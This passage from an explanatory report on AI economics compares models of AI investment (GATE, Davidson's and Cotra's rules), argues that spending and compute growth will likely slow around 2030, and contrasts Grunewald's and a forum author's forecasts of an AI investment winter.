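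In GATE, a single imaginary planner decides how much of the economy's output to consume and how much to invest in AI, to make people as well off as possible over time. Under the model's standard assumptions, the planner invests many times more than companies actually spent in 2025, partly because the planner counts everyone's gains, while a company earns only what its customers pay. A real investor may also doubt that automation will happen as the model assumes, and can't borrow against the whole world's future income. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how much could be worth spending than for predicting how much people will spend.

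Davidson's rule and GATE both make investment depend on results, while Cotra's rule raises spending on a schedule regardless of sales. Linking investment to results seems better, since commercial payoff has had such a large effect on AI budgets. But it requires forecasters to predict what AI will be able to do before they can predict how much money will be available to improve it.

### Why progress might slow around 2030

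Spending can't keep growing several-fold a year for long. Benjamin Todd, in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), argues that by around 2030 money, electricity, chip production and the supply of skilled researchers will all be close to their limits. Progress will then slow markedly unless AI has become useful enough to raise those limits or speed up research.

Recent figures suggest that funding limits may matter even earlier. If Anthropic's spending on research computing rose fivefold a year for three more years, it would reach some $740 billion in the first half of 2029, about as much as the four largest hyperscalers together plan to invest in all of 2026. If the hyperscalers' spending grew 3.2-fold a year, it would reach roughly $77 trillion in 2030, well over half of the world's current annual output.

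Companies are already planning for slower growth. One analyst expects the hyperscalers to spend $1 trillion in 2027, 37% more than in 2026. If hardware also delivers 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, they would buy about 1.9 times as much computing power as in 2026. Developers could still increase their largest training runs faster than this for a while by giving those runs a larger share of the available chips.

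A transformed economy would provide more money, but perhaps not enough to keep budgets growing at the old rate for long. Suppose AI adds 10% to world output, or about $12 trillion a year. If the companies selling AI collect a third of the gain and spend half of that on computing, they have $2 trillion a year to spend. Even that is less than three times the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026, so it would pay for less than one more year of growth at the old rate. To keep up that rate after 2030, AI would have to make the economy grow much faster every year, or make chips and research much cheaper.

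Revenue from AI can therefore only delay the slowdown. An AI that does research well could prevent it, at least for a time, by improving the methods directly. METR found no clear sign that limits on algorithmic progress, computing power or data would stop Anthropic from advancing in the next 12 months, though it was not confident. That finding is compatible with a slowdown in 2029 or 2030.

The slower rate of progress that Todd describes could still be fast. On a flat budget with unchanged algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow more than eightfold a year. Even in the worst case in the flat-budget table, it would double every year and grow by a factor of more than 1,000 in a decade. Investors who had paid for much faster growth might still be disappointed, and budgets could fall if they withdrew.

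### Two forecasts of an AI winter

In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. In 2024 another forum author put the chance of both a large fall in AI investment and a crash in AI companies' shares within five years, each lasting at least three months, at 80% or more.

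Grunewald was answering William Eden, an investor who thought that AI systems were too unreliable to earn much and that the hardware to improve them was running out. Grunewald replied that AI looks unreliable because people pay attention to the hardest things it can almost do, and that it usually gets better quickly at any particular task. He also thought that most investors were betting on ordinary products, so they wouldn't necessarily leave if AI failed to transform the world. If an AI winter came, he thought the most likely causes were that larger models would stop getting better, that AI would keep failing in unfamiliar situations, or that developers would run out of good data.

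He also expected ChatGPT and similar products to be profitable within a year or two. This was too optimistic for OpenAI as a whole, which still made a very large loss in 2025, but investors covered the loss and his main forecast has held so far.

The forum author doubted that the industry could keep investing more than $600 billion a year with so little revenue and no profit at the main AI companies. The author's confidence rose to 90%, returned to 80%, and then dropped to 40% after the 2024 US election, because the author had underestimated technology leaders' influence on the government. It rose to 70% as Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals and a recession seemed more likely.

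Both forecasts could come true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose companies normally invest $100 billion in AI each month, but in a panic they cut this to $40 billion for four months while AI shares crash, then return to normal. The forum author would be right. But investment for the year would be $960 billion instead of $1,200 billion, and this 20% fall would be too small to count as a winter by Grunewald's definition. Almost any fall large enough to meet that definition would also meet the forum author's, provided shares crashed too, so the forum author's probability should be higher even if the two agreed about everything else.

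They probably disagreed, since 5% is far from 70% or 80% even for different events, and the forum author explicitly expected a winter. But we can't tell how much they disagreed without a probability from each for the same fall over the same period.

Neither event is quite an AI winter in the usual sense. Three months is too short for a lasting fall. A fall by half is severe, but investment has grown so much since 2023 that half of the hyperscalers' current spending would still far exceed what they spent when Grunewald wrote. He acknowledged in the comments that his definition might be too broad, because AI could still transform the world within five years even if investment halved. The share falls of autumn 2026 don't yet meet the forum author's criterion either, because the largest companies raised their investment plans during the same months.
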